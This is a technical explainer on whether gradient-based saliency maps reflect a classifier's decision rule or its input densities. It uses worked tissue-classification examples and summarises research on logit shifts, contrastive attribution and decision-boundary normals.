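# Whether gradient-based attribution methods show a classifier's decision boundary or the distribution of its inputs

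## What attribution maps are computed from and the two things they might show

An attribution map, or saliency map, gives each feature of an input, such as each pixel of an image, a number for how much it supposedly mattered to a model's output. These maps are usually displayed as heat maps. Researchers use them in medical imaging, for example. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* describes neural networks that sort images of tissue into two classes, with a heat map for each decision. Every pixel gets a value between −1 and 1, shown in red if it counts in favour of the class and in blue if it counts against it.

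Suppose an auditor has to check a network of this sort before a hospital buys it. The network labels a slide as tumour, and the heat map has a red patch over a cluster of large nuclei. The auditor wants to know which rule the network follows. The patch might show that the network separates tumour from healthy tissue by the size of the nuclei, and would change its answer if they were smaller. Or it might mark something that tumour slides typically contain, whether or not healthy slides contain it too. In that case the auditor has learned what tumour slides look like, but little about how the network decides.

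Many attribution methods start from a gradient, the rates at which an output changes with each pixel. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) proposes that these gradients reflect how the inputs of each class are distributed. It contrasts this with the common assumption that they carry information about how a model tells classes apart.

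### Classifiers, logits and densities

A classifier takes an input $x$, a vector of numbers such as pixel values, and gives a probability to each of $C$ classes. A neural network usually does this in two steps. It first computes one raw number per class, the logit $f_i(x)$, which can be positive or negative. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p(y=i\mid x)=\frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{C}e^{f_j(x)}}$$

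Training adjusts the network to lower the cross-entropy loss, $\ell_i(x)=-\log p(y=i\mid x)$, where $i$ is the correct class. The loss is close to zero when the network gives the correct class a probability near one, and it grows without limit as that probability falls towards zero.

The function $p(y\mid x)$, called the discriminative rule, determines the decision boundary, which is the set of inputs where the two most probable classes tie. Classes with equal probabilities also have equal logits, so the boundary between classes $i$ and $j$ lies where $f_i(x)=f_j(x)$. Two networks with the same $p(y\mid x)$ make the same decisions with the same confidence on every slide, even if they differ internally.

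The class-conditional density $p(x\mid y)$ describes how inputs of a given class are distributed. A tumour slide with very odd staining has a low density among tumour slides, even if no pathologist would hesitate over the diagnosis. The density $p(x)$ covers all the classes pooled together. For any density, statisticians call the gradient of its logarithm with respect to the input the score. It points in the direction in which the input becomes more probable fastest. (Papers on image classifiers also write "class score" for a logit, which is a different thing.)

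### Which output the gradient belongs to

An input gradient is the vector of derivatives of a model output with respect to the input features. The output used varies between papers. *Robust Explainability* (Nielsen, Dera and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial on gradient-based attribution methods, allows either a logit or a softmax probability. Choosing one over the other can reverse the sign of a feature's attribution.

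A toy network with two features and two classes, A and B, has logits $f_A=2x_1+x_2$ and $f_B=-x_1+3x_2$. At the input $x=(2,3)$ both logits equal 7, so the input is on the decision boundary and each class has probability one half.

| Gradient, for class A | Formula | Value at (2, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Logit gradient | $\nabla f_A$ | (2, 1) |
| Log-odds gradient | $\nabla(f_A-f_B)$ | (3, −2) |
| Log-probability gradient | $\nabla\log p_A=(1-p_A)\,\nabla(f_A-f_B)$ | (1.5, −1) |
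| Loss gradient | $-\nabla\log p_A$ | (−1.5, 1) |

The logit gradient and the log-odds gradient have opposite signs for $x_2$. Raising $x_2$ raises the logit of A, so the $x_2$ entry of the logit gradient is positive. But it raises the logit of B three times as fast, which makes A less probable, so the $x_2$ entry of the log-odds gradient is negative. The log-odds gradient gets its name from the identity $f_A-f_B=\log(p_A/p_B)$. This difference depends only on the predicted probabilities, whereas a single logit does not, since one can add the same function to all logits without changing any probability.

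With more than two classes, the log-probability gradient is the logit gradient minus an average of all the logit gradients, weighted by the predicted probabilities:

$$\nabla\log p_i=\nabla f_i-\sum_j p_j\nabla f_j$$

The loss gradient is the log-probability gradient with its sign reversed. The gradient of the probability is $p_i\nabla\log p_i$, which has the same direction as the log-probability gradient but shrinks towards zero when the network is nearly certain.

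That shrinking is one reason many methods use logits. *Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) recommends computing contributions to the logits so that confident predictions do not get faint maps. It also points out that a feature that adds equally to every logit would then get credit, even though it has no effect on the softmax output. To correct for this, it subtracts from each weight into the softmax layer the average of the weights from the same unit to all the classes.

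### How the methods turn gradients into maps

Let $S_c(x)$ stand for whichever output of class $c$ a method differentiates, usually the logit. The plain gradient map of Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, is

$$M_i=\left|\frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

The method takes an image and a class and returns one non-negative number per pixel. It needs a single backward pass, in which the standard training algorithm carries derivatives from the output back to the pixels. The map uses the absolute values of these derivatives, so it doesn't show whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the class score. For a colour image, each pixel gets the largest absolute value across its colour channels.

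Gradient times input keeps the sign and multiplies by the pixel value:

$$R_i=x_i\,\frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Multiplying the gradient by the image, pixel by pixel, gives each pixel a signed contribution. Shrikumar and colleagues interpret this contribution as a first-order approximation to the effect on the output of setting the pixel to zero. In the toy network, the contributions to the logit of A are 4 and 3, which add up to the logit, 7. The contributions to the log-odds are 6 and −6, which add up to zero because the input is on the decision boundary.

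Both formulas depend on the slope at one point, and a slope can be zero where a feature matters a great deal. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example $f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU is the function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Between $x=0$ and $x=2$ the output rises from 0 to 1, but it is flat beyond $x=1$, so the gradient at $x=2$ is zero. Their method, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the input:

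$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial S_c\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Integrated gradients takes an image and a baseline, often an all-black image, and returns signed contributions that add up to $S_c(x)-S_c(x')$, a property known as completeness. In the flat example, the average slope is one half and the distance from the baseline is 2, so the attribution is 1, the whole change in output. In practice, the integral takes 20 to 300 gradient computations. New work still often builds on this method, and *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes that replacing the straight line with another path preserves completeness.

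SmoothGrad addresses a different nuisance. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, observed that the derivative for a single pixel can swing sharply between two images that a person cannot tell apart. They average the maps of many noisy copies of the image:

$$\hat M_c(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}M_c(x+\varepsilon_k),\qquad \varepsilon_k\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2)$$

Here $M_c$ is the gradient map for class $c$. The method takes an image, a noise level $\sigma$ and a number of copies $n$, and returns a smoother map. Smilkov and colleagues judged the results by eye. They found noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the pixel range a good compromise, and saw little change beyond 50 copies.

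Three further methods work inside the network:

- Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, takes the grids of pattern detections in the last convolutional layer, weights each grid by the average gradient of the class logit with respect to it, and keeps the positive part of their sum as a coarse heat map.
- Guided backpropagation, from Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, runs the backward pass but also sets negative signals to zero at every ReLU, so that the result is no longer a true gradient.
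- Layer-wise relevance propagation, from Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, splits a class output among the units of the layer below according to their contributions, and repeats this down to the pixels.

The tissue heat maps come from layer-wise relevance propagation, which is not obviously a gradient method. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, proved that a common version of it equals gradient times input when ReLUs are the network's only nonlinearities. The tissue maps use a mixture of propagation rules, so the equality does not hold exactly for them.

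### How Bayes' rule links the two readings

The discriminative rule and the class-conditional density are two parts of one joint distribution, and Bayes' rule connects them:

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{p(x\mid y)\,p(y)}{p(x)}$$

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\log p(y\mid x)=\log p(x\mid y)+\log p(y)-\log p(x)$$

Now differentiate with respect to $x$. The overall frequency of a class, $p(y)$, does not depend on the particular input, so its term vanishes:

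$$\nabla_x\log p(y\mid x)=\nabla_x\log p(x\mid y)-\nabla_x\log p(x)$$

The left side is the gradient of the discriminative rule. The right side contains the score of the class and the score of all inputs pooled. The two readings of a map differ by the pooled score, which doesn't contain $y$ and is therefore the same vector for every class. The pooled score is also the average of the class scores, weighted by how probable each class is for that input.

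A two-feature version of the tissue case shows how large the difference can be. Let $x_1$ be nucleus size and $x_2$ stain strength, both in standardised units. Tumour and healthy slides are equally common, and each class follows a normal distribution with variance 1 in each feature and no correlation between them. The tumour mean is $(1,0)$ and the healthy mean is $(-1,0)$, so staining has nothing to do with the diagnosis. For such a normal distribution, the score is the mean minus the input.

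A heavily stained slide with nuclei of middling size, $x=(0,2)$, has a tumour score of $(1,-2)$ and a healthy score of $(-1,-2)$. Both classes are equally probable at this point, so the pooled score is the average of the two scores, $(0,-2)$. Subtracting it from the tumour score leaves $(1,0)$, where the staining component is zero because the decision rule ignores staining. An auditor who mistook the tumour score for the decision rule would conclude that staining matters twice as much as nuclear size.

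The identity does not determine which of these vectors the gradient of a trained network's logit resembles. Cross-entropy training constrains only $p(y\mid x)$, but *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues, 2019) proposed that the same classifier can also be read as a model of the joint distribution of inputs and classes.

### The assumption that large gradients mark relevant features

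Reading gradients as explanations of individual decisions goes back to *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009). For two classes, they defined the explanation of a decision as the gradient of the predicted probability of the positive class. The sign of each entry indicates whether a small increase in that feature would raise or lower the probability. They interpreted features with large absolute entries as the ones that influence the decision.

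One example from Baehrens and colleagues uses measurements of iris flowers, with *Iris versicolor* as one class and two other species as the other. The explanation vectors distinguished *Iris setosa* from *versicolor* by its smaller petals and *Iris virginica* by its larger ones. The classifier produced labels without usable probabilities, so they estimated a density for each class and applied Bayes' rule to get $p(y\mid x)$. They then differentiated this discriminative rule, using the class densities only to calculate it.

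Simonyan and colleagues applied the idea to deep image classifiers, using an argument from linear models. If a logit is a weighted sum of pixels, $w_c^{\top}x+b_c$, the size of each weight gives the importance of its pixel. A linear function whose weights are the gradient approximates a deep network's logit near a given image, even though the network as a whole is far from linear. A small change to a pixel moves the logit most where the gradient is large, and Simonyan and colleagues expected such pixels to lie on the object.

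The earlier paper differentiated a probability, and the later one differentiated a logit. In a related experiment, where they generated images to represent a class, Simonyan and colleagues said they avoided probabilities because lowering the logits of other classes can raise a class's probability, and they wanted to concentrate on the class in question. That choice is sensible for generating a typical image of a goose, but when an auditor asks how a network separates tumour from healthy tissue, the decision depends on the logit for healthy tissue as much as on the logit for tumour.

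In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) later stated a testable version of the assumption that features with larger gradients are more relevant to the model's prediction. They point out that Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation all rely on adapted versions of it. If a logit gradient is closer to the score of a class (the gradient of the class's log density with respect to the input), the assumption loses its justification, because a large entry then means that changing that feature would quickly make the input more or less typical of its class.

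A map may also mostly reflect the test image, rather than the rule or the density. Smilkov and colleagues warned that when the gradient is multiplied by the input, a sharp edge in a photograph can produce an edge in the final map even if the gradient has none. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) separates Integrated Gradients into two factors, the accumulated gradients and the distance between input and baseline. The distance doesn't depend on the network, and with a baseline of zeros it is the image itself. The auditor's heat map could therefore show a crisp outline of the nuclei only because the nuclei have crisp outlines on the slide.

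## Why one class's logit gradient does not determine the decision rule

Two networks can give the same probabilities for every possible slide and still have different logit gradients, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Srinivas and Fleuret used this familiar property to argue against treating a single logit's gradient as a description of the decision rule.

### Adding the same function to every logit

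Take a network with logits $f_1,\dots,f_C$ and any differentiable function $g(x)$ of the input. Now build a second network with logits $\tilde f_i=f_i+g$. In its softmax, the factor $e^{g(x)}$ appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels:

$$\tilde p_i=\frac{e^{f_i(x)+g(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)+g(x)}}=\frac{e^{g(x)}\,e^{f_i(x)}}{e^{g(x)}\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}=p_i$$

This holds at every input, so the two networks have the same discriminative rule and the same decision boundary. The loss is minus the logarithm of one of these probabilities, so it stays the same too, and so does its gradient. Differentiating the loss directly confirms this:

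$$\nabla\tilde\ell_i=-(\nabla f_i+\nabla g)+\sum_j p_j(\nabla f_j+\nabla g)=\nabla\ell_i$$

The two $\nabla g$ terms cancel because the probabilities add up to one. In the gradient of a single logit there is nothing to cancel the extra term:

$$\nabla\tilde f_i=\nabla f_i+\nabla g$$

Since $g$ is arbitrary, the logit gradient at any one input can be any vector, including an image of the hospital's logo. To give class $i$ the gradient $v$ at an input $x_0$, choose $g(x)=(v-\nabla f_i(x_0))^{\top}x$.

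Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives $f_i=\log p_i+A$, where $A=\log\sum_j e^{f_j}$ is the same for every class. If two networks give the same probabilities, their logits can therefore differ only in $A$. Changing $A$ shifts every logit by the same amount, so the differences between logits are the same in both networks.

### Two networks that make identical predictions

The two-feature tissue case, with nucleus size $x_1$ and stain strength $x_2$, makes this concrete. Network A uses the log density of each class as its logit:

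$$f_{\text{tumour}}=-\tfrac12(x_1-1)^2-\tfrac12x_2^2-\log 2\pi,\qquad f_{\text{healthy}}=-\tfrac12(x_1+1)^2-\tfrac12x_2^2-\log 2\pi$$

Network B has logits $x_1$ and $-x_1$. Each logit of network A equals the matching logit of B plus $g(x)=-\tfrac12(x_1^2+x_2^2+1)-\log 2\pi$, so the log-odds are $2x_1$ in both networks.

Both networks give tumour a probability of 0.73 for a heavily stained slide with slightly large nuclei, $x=(0.5,2)$. The gradient of the tumour logit is $(0.5,-2)$ for A and $(1,0)$ for B. An auditor would report from A's map that staining matters four times as much as nucleus size, and from B's map that staining doesn't matter at all. The second report is correct for both networks, since changing the staining doesn't change either network's probabilities.

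| Map for the tumour class at (0.5, 2) | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Logit gradient | (0.5, −2) | (1, 0) |
| Gradient times input, on the logit | (0.25, −4) | (0.5, 0) |
| SmoothGrad, on the logit, keeping signs | (0.5, −2) | (1, 0) |
| Integrated Gradients, on the logit, baseline (0, 0) | (0.375, −2) | (0.5, 0) |
| Log-odds gradient | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Log-probability gradient | (0.54, 0) | (0.54, 0) |
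| Gradient of the logit minus the mean logit | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

### Methods that inherit the problem

Gradient times input adds $x_i\,\partial g/\partial x_i$ to each feature's score, which is why staining gets −4 in network A. SmoothGrad adds the slope of $g$ averaged over many noisy copies of the image. This averaging can remove a part of $g$ that fluctuates within the range of the noise, but the slope of $g$ in the example changes steadily, so its average equals the slope at the original slide.

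Integrated Gradients can also attribute importance to effects that are irrelevant to the prediction, even though its attributions correctly add up to the change in the output. When the output is $f_i+g$, the attributions are those of $f_i$ plus those of $g$, and those of $g$ add up to $g(x)-g(x')$, where $x'$ is the baseline. In network A, that sum is −2.125, of which −2 goes to staining. Choosing a baseline with $g(x')=g(x)$ would not solve the problem, since $g$ could still add 3 to one feature's attribution and subtract 3 from another's.

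*Why Not Other Classes?* (Wang and Wang, 2022) notes that Integrated Gradients was proposed for explaining probabilities. But classifiers written in PyTorch, a widely used programming library, usually output logits, so popular attribution tools often apply the method to a logit instead.

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, built the shift into VGG19, an image classifier trained on the ImageNet photographs. They added the same quantity to all its logits: ten times the total activation at the top-left position of the last pooling layer. The probabilities and the Grad-CAM maps computed from them did not change, but the maps computed from a logit moved to the top-left corner of the picture, whether the class was a soccer ball, a maze or a dog. The paper tests only a few pictures. The probabilities and their maps must stay the same for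 every picture, but the logit map need not move to the corner. Grad-CAM averages each grid's gradient over all positions, so the added term raises the weight of every grid equally and can brighten the map wherever the total activation is high. Training would not remove the added term, because the loss does not depend on it.

### Comparing a class with its rivals

Adding $g$ to every logit doesn't change anything that can be computed from the probabilities alone, such as a log-probability or the difference between two logits. Subtracting the mean of all the logits from a class's logit also removes $g$, because the mean contains $g$ too, and leaves the average log-odds of the class against every class. A two-class network with a single output and a sigmoid, the two-class version of softmax, needs no correction because its output is already the log-odds.

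Class-contrastive attribution builds on this by subtracting the maps of rival classes from the map of the class in question. With more than two classes there is a choice of what to subtract. Max contrast subtracts the gradient of the strongest rival's logit, and mean contrast subtracts the plain average over all rivals. Wang and Wang proposed weighting each rival by how probable it is:

$$\nabla f_i-\sum_{j\neq i}\alpha_j\nabla f_j,\qquad \alpha_j=\frac{p_j}{1-p_i}$$

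Multiplying this weighted contrast by $1-p_i$ gives $\nabla f_i-\sum_j p_j\nabla f_j$, the gradient of the log-probability. One backward pass from the probability is therefore enough to compute the same map up to a positive factor. Wang and Wang show that this also holds for gradient times input, and for Grad-CAM without its last step, which discards negative values.

In one of their examples, a network gave a photograph of a black-footed albatross a probability of 0.22 for the correct class and 0.73 for northern fulmar. They blurred the pixels with negative values in the albatross map, which should make the albatross more probable. With the ordinary Grad-CAM map, its probability fell below 0.05. That map had positive values over most of the bird, although the same features raised the fulmar's logit even more. With the weighted contrast, the albatross's probability rose to 0.84.

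They repeated this kind of test on five collections of similar-looking categories, including birds, aircraft and cars. They used only images whose second-ranked class had a probability above 0.1, and measured that class's share of the top two classes' combined probability. For the birds, this share was 0.29 on the original images. When they blurred everything except the regions with positive values for the second-ranked class, the share rose to 0.41 with ordinary Grad-CAM and to 0.78 with the weighted version.

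Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated the bird test with their own code and got 0.46 and 0.76. They also found an error in a published equation, and their heat maps had much larger negative areas than the original ones. Their main reservation is that a map derived from the probability is almost guaranteed to do well in a test that measures changes in probability. They also ran the test on images where the second-ranked class had a probability below 0.1. Keeping the positive regions of the top class in these images gave almost the same result with either map (0.981 and 0.979), though the negative regions of the weighted map were still somewhat better at lowering the probability. The contrast between classes is most useful when the network gives them similar probabilities.

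*Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* (Setpal and Liu, 2026) applies this idea to training. It starts from a relative of Grad-CAM whose entries add up to the logit. Adding the same pattern to every class's map leaves the prediction unchanged, so the method subtracts one class's map from another's. The entries of each difference add up to the log-odds between the two classes, and the full set of differences is enough to calculate the probabilities. The probabilities do not determine the maps, however, because the maps also depend on the features in the last convolutional layer, which can differ between networks with identical predictions.

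Setpal and Liu then penalised the parts of these maps that fall on the background. On ImageNet photographs with replaced backgrounds, accuracy rose from 74.8 to 75.8 per cent, while two earlier methods that also use a network's maps to guide its training reached 73.8 and 74.8. They suspect that the shift limited the earlier methods, but their other results make this hard to confirm. On a two-class bird task where the ordinary map is already contrastive, their method scored 73 per cent under changed backgrounds, against 54 and 51 for the same two methods, so much of the advantage must come from the new loss function.

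Oh and Noh (2025), in *Beyond Softmax*, avoid the shift without subtracting maps. They train a second set of outputs in which each class has its own yes-or-no probability, which fixes its logit completely. On ImageNet, taking the Grad-CAM map from these outputs raised a localisation score from 37.0 to 44.7 for one network and lowered it from 41.1 to 40.3 for another. However, such a map explains the new outputs, while the original softmax still makes the decision.

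In *Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals*, Eckstein, Jefferis and colleagues (2021) replace the usual baseline with a version of the image that a generative network has translated into the rival class. The attribution method then compares the two images, and pixels that are the same in both receive zero attribution. The comparison uses class probabilities, which the shift $g$ does not affect. If it used a logit, the attribution would include the difference in $g$ between the two images.

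### Loss gradients are unstable for another reason

Srinivas and Fleuret have a second, weaker objection that applies even to loss gradients, which the shift does not change. Two networks with almost the same loss can have very different loss gradients. For example, adding a small, fast ripple $\varepsilon\sin(mx)$ to a loss changes its value by at most $\varepsilon$ but can change its slope by as much as $m\varepsilon$. With $D$ input features, the absolute changes in the gradient can add up to $m\varepsilon D$, which grows without limit as $m$ increases.

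Suppose the log-odds in network B become $2x_1+0.001\sin(10{,}000\,x_2)$. No probability changes by more than 0.00025, and the decision boundary moves by at most 0.0005 units of nucleus size. But the derivative of the log-odds with respect to staining now varies between −10 and 10, while the derivative with respect to nucleus size stays at 2.

Here the gradient describes the rule correctly, but at a scale too fine to be useful to the auditor. Averaging is a good remedy. SmoothGrad with noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ multiplies the slope of the ripple by $e^{-m^2\sigma^2/2}$, which is practically zero for $\sigma=0.01$. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros would attribute at most 0.001 to staining. Contrast does not help, because the ripple is in the log-odds themselves. The problem can be worse in rougher networks, and a limit on how fast a network's slopes can change also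 limits how severe it can be.

Loss gradients also shrink when a prediction is confident. In the two-class example, the loss gradient for tumour is $-(1-p)$ times the log-odds gradient, where $p$ is the probability of tumour. At $x_1=0.5$, the nucleus entry of the loss gradient has magnitude 0.54. At $x_1=3$, where $p=0.9975$, it is only 0.005, although the log-odds gradient is 2 at both points. Srinivas and Fleuret warn that noise, for example from the randomness of training, can easily swamp such a small signal.

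That warning seems too strong for a map of a single image. The factor $1-p$ scales noise from the logits and everything else equally, so the relative sizes of the entries do not change. The fading matters for rounding errors, for comparing the strength of maps between images, and for SmoothGrad, whose average depends mostly on the noisy copies the network is least certain about. Using the log-odds avoids all three problems.

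### How large the shift is in trained networks

The proof shows that a logit gradient can fail to reflect the decision rule, but not that this happens in normally trained networks. In the examples so far, someone added $g$ by hand. Srinivas and Fleuret call it an open question why trained networks have such orderly logit gradients, and propose that the networks' logits resemble class log densities, as in network A.

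*Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) points out that training does not encourage any systematic relationship between image features and logit shifts. A short calculation suggests how much of a shift to expect. The derivative of the loss with respect to a logit is $p_j-1$ for the correct class and $p_j$ for each of the others, and these derivatives sum to zero. If the last layer is linear, gradient descent therefore leaves the average of the classes' weight vectors at its initial value, or shrinks it towards zero if training includes weight decay.

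The average of the classes' weight vectors determines the mean logit, and it is already short before training when there are many classes. If the weights are independent and random, the average is about 3 per cent as long as a single class's vector for 1,000 classes, and about 70 per cent as long for two. The shift it adds to every logit is probably small in an ordinary ImageNet network, but may be sizeable in a two-output tumour classifier trained with little weight decay.

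Experiments with many classes fit this. *DiffGradCAM* (Piland, Sweet and Czajka, 2025) compared ordinary Grad-CAM with contrastive versions on 5,000 ImageNet pictures and four kinds of network, and reported that mean contrast can reproduce the ordinary maps. Wang and Wang saw the same on 200 bird species, and so did Eriksson and colleagues. Mean contrast removes any shift, so if it barely changes a map, there was little shift to remove.

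The probabilities thus nearly determined the logit gradient in those networks. The gradient was still a poor guide to the choice between the leading classes, as the albatross shows, because the average of 199 other species does not closely resemble a fulmar. Wang and Wang also perturbed ImageNet pictures along various gradients in nine trained networks. Following the logit gradient raised the logit without matching gains in probability and accuracy. Eriksson and colleagues confirmed this after learning that the original experiment had used a perturbation limit three times the published one.

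Other comparisons also find that the choice of output affects attribution results. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) tests methods on networks with planted triggers, where the responsible pixels are known, and finds that the scores of gradient-based methods change markedly between logits and probabilities. In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026), a variant of Integrated Gradients scored worse on the logit than on the probability in all nine settings. The paper's explanation is that saturated logits produce unstable gradients, so the result is not direct evidence of a shift.

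Srinivas and Fleuret advise practitioners to avoid logit gradients. Wang and Wang are more lenient because, in their experiments, maps from logits were better at locating the object, while maps from probabilities were better at showing what separates the classes. An auditor who has only a logit map can check for a shift by computing the gradient of the mean logit, which takes one more backward pass. If this gradient is small compared with the logit gradient, the shift is negligible for that slide. For a two-class tumour network, the log-odds gradient takes a single backward pass and doesn't need this check.

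## When a gradient points across the decision boundary

Adding the same function to every logit does not change the log-odds gradient. At the decision boundary, this gradient is perpendicular to the boundary, so it points in the most direct direction across. This is the case in which a gradient can best be read as a description of the decision rule.

### Why the log-odds gradient is perpendicular to the boundary

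Write $F=f_i-f_j$ for the log-odds of class $i$ against class $j$. The boundary between the two classes is the set of inputs where $F(x)=0$. If an input moves within the boundary along a path $x(t)$, then $F$ stays at zero, and so does its rate of change:

$$\frac{d}{dt}F(x(t))=\nabla F\cdot x'(t)=0$$

This holds for every path within the boundary, so the gradient, unless it is zero, is perpendicular to the boundary. Such a vector is called a normal. The gradient of a single logit may not be perpendicular to the boundary, because one logit can vary along the boundary as long as the other varies with it, as in network A from the tissue example.

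Away from the boundary, by the same argument, the gradient is perpendicular to the level set through the input, which is the set of all inputs with the same log-odds. This level set may run in quite a different direction from the boundary, unless the log-odds are linear, in which case all the level sets are parallel to the boundary.

The shortest path from an input to a smooth decision boundary meets the boundary at a right angle, because otherwise moving the endpoint along the boundary would shorten the path. The smallest change that flips the decision is therefore in the direction of the normal at the nearest boundary point.

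### A boundary in the shape of an ellipse

Suppose a classifier has the log-odds $F(x)=1-x_1^2-4x_2^2$, so it predicts class A inside an ellipse and class B outside. At the input $(0.5,0.1)$, the log-odds are 0.71 and the gradient is $(-2x_1,-8x_2)=(-1.0,-0.8)$, so a gradient map would rank feature 1 first.

The nearest boundary point is about $(0.61,0.39)$. Reaching it takes a change of 0.11 in feature 1 and 0.29 in feature 2, so the smallest change that flips the prediction is mostly in feature 2. Changing one feature at a time gives the same ranking, since the prediction flips after a change of 0.33 in feature 2 or 0.48 in feature 1.

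The gradient correctly ranks the features by how much they change the output over a very small step. But the slope for feature 2 steepens four times as fast as the slope for feature 1, and at the nearest boundary point the gradient is $(-1.23,-3.16)$, 30 degrees away from the gradient at the input. This affects the ranking more than the distance to the boundary. A straight line against the original gradient reaches the boundary after 0.35, compared with 0.32 for the shortest route.

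The smallest change also depends on the features' units. If someone recorded feature 2 in units half as large, its values would double and the ellipse would become a circle. The smallest change would then be 0.43 in feature 1 and 0.17 in feature 2, which reverses the ranking. Pixels share a scale, so image studies normally use the Euclidean distance between pixel values.

### Networks made of linear pieces

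Many image classifiers use ReLUs, so their decision boundaries consist of flat pieces. Each ReLU unit is either on or off for a given input. Inputs with the same pattern of active units form a region with flat sides, and within that region every logit is linear, with a constant gradient. When moving to the next region switches one unit on or off, the log-odds gradient jumps by a multiple of that unit's effective weight vector. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) uses these jumps to reconstruct a network's weights from its predicted labels.

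The gradient at an input can thus belong to no piece of the boundary at all. Take a small network with the log-odds

$$F(x)=1-x_1-4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-0.2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-0.5)$$

At $(0,0)$ both ReLUs are off and the gradient is $(-1,0)$, which attributes the output entirely to feature 1. If the same linear function applied everywhere, the boundary would be the line $x_1=1$. But once $x_1$ passes 0.5, the second ReLU switches on and the log-odds stop falling, so no change to feature 1 alone can flip the decision. The nearest boundary point is about $(0.11,0.42)$, where the gradient is $(-1,-4)$.

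### Smoother networks and better alignment

Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2022), in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, asked when the gradient at an input still resembles the normal at the nearest boundary point $x'$. Suppose the gradient $g$ changes by at most $\lambda$ per unit of distance around the input. Then

$$\lVert g(x')-g(x)\rVert\le\lambda\,\lVert x'-x\rVert$$

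The result follows directly from the assumption. In the ellipse example, $\lambda$ is 8, so the bound is 2.5. The actual difference is 2.4. The bound is small when the gradient changes slowly or the boundary is close.

Their second result concerns a network smoothed by averaging its outputs over Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. For a one-layer network with logits $\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i^{\top}x)$, the smoothed gradient is

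$$g(x)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{w_i^{\top}x}{\sigma\lVert w_i\rVert}\right)w_i$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. More noise makes $\Phi$ vary less between the input and the boundary, so the two gradients become more alike. However, both always point along $w_i$, whatever the noise. The theorem shows only that their lengths become similar, which is a weak basis for a claim about direction.

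For deeper networks, Wang and colleagues relied on experiments with publicly available ResNet50 image classifiers, some with ordinary training and some with adversarial training. Adversarial training uses images slightly altered to mislead the network, and aims to produce a robust model, meaning one whose output barely changes when the input changes slightly. They tested 1,500 correctly classified images from ImageNet and 5,000 from CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs. For each image, they measured the Euclidean distance between its gradient and the gradient at the nearest boundary point they could find.

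| Data | Training | Average distance to boundary | Gap between the two gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 0.548 | 8.48 |
| ImageNet | Robust, total change up to 3.0 | 2.617 | 0.41 |
| ImageNet | Robust, each pixel value up to 4/255 | 2.058 | 2.25 |
| ImageNet | Robust, each pixel value up to 8/255 | 1.949 | 1.61 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 0.120 | 59.96 |
| CIFAR-10 | Robust, total change up to 0.5 | 1.096 | 1.23 |

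In the best ImageNet case, the gap fell by a factor of 20 even though the boundary was almost five times as far away. Wang and colleagues concluded that robust models' gradients align better with boundary normals, and that this makes their maps clearer. (Such gradients may also come to resemble the data distribution, which is a separate effect.)

Part of the fall in the gap could come from shorter gradients. A robust network's output changes slowly, so its gradients tend to be short, and two short vectors are close together even if they point in different directions. If every gradient shrank to a twentieth of its length, the gap would shrink by the same factor without any improvement in alignment. The angle between the vectors would show whether alignment had improved, but the published gaps are not scaled by gradient length.

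Wang and colleagues also treated the gradient of a single logit as the normal to the decision boundary, though the two can point in different directions. Differentiating the log-odds between the two tied classes instead would fix this without an extra backward pass.

### Two methods that start from the boundary

Since an ordinary network's gradient can miss the nearby boundary, Wang and colleagues proposed to look for the boundary first:

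1. Record the class $c$ that the network predicts for the input $x$.
2. Search for the closest input $x'$ to which the network gives a different class.
3. For a Boundary-based Saliency Map, return the gradient of the logit of $c$ at $x'$. For Boundary-based Integrated Gradients, run Integrated Gradients from $x'$ to $x$.

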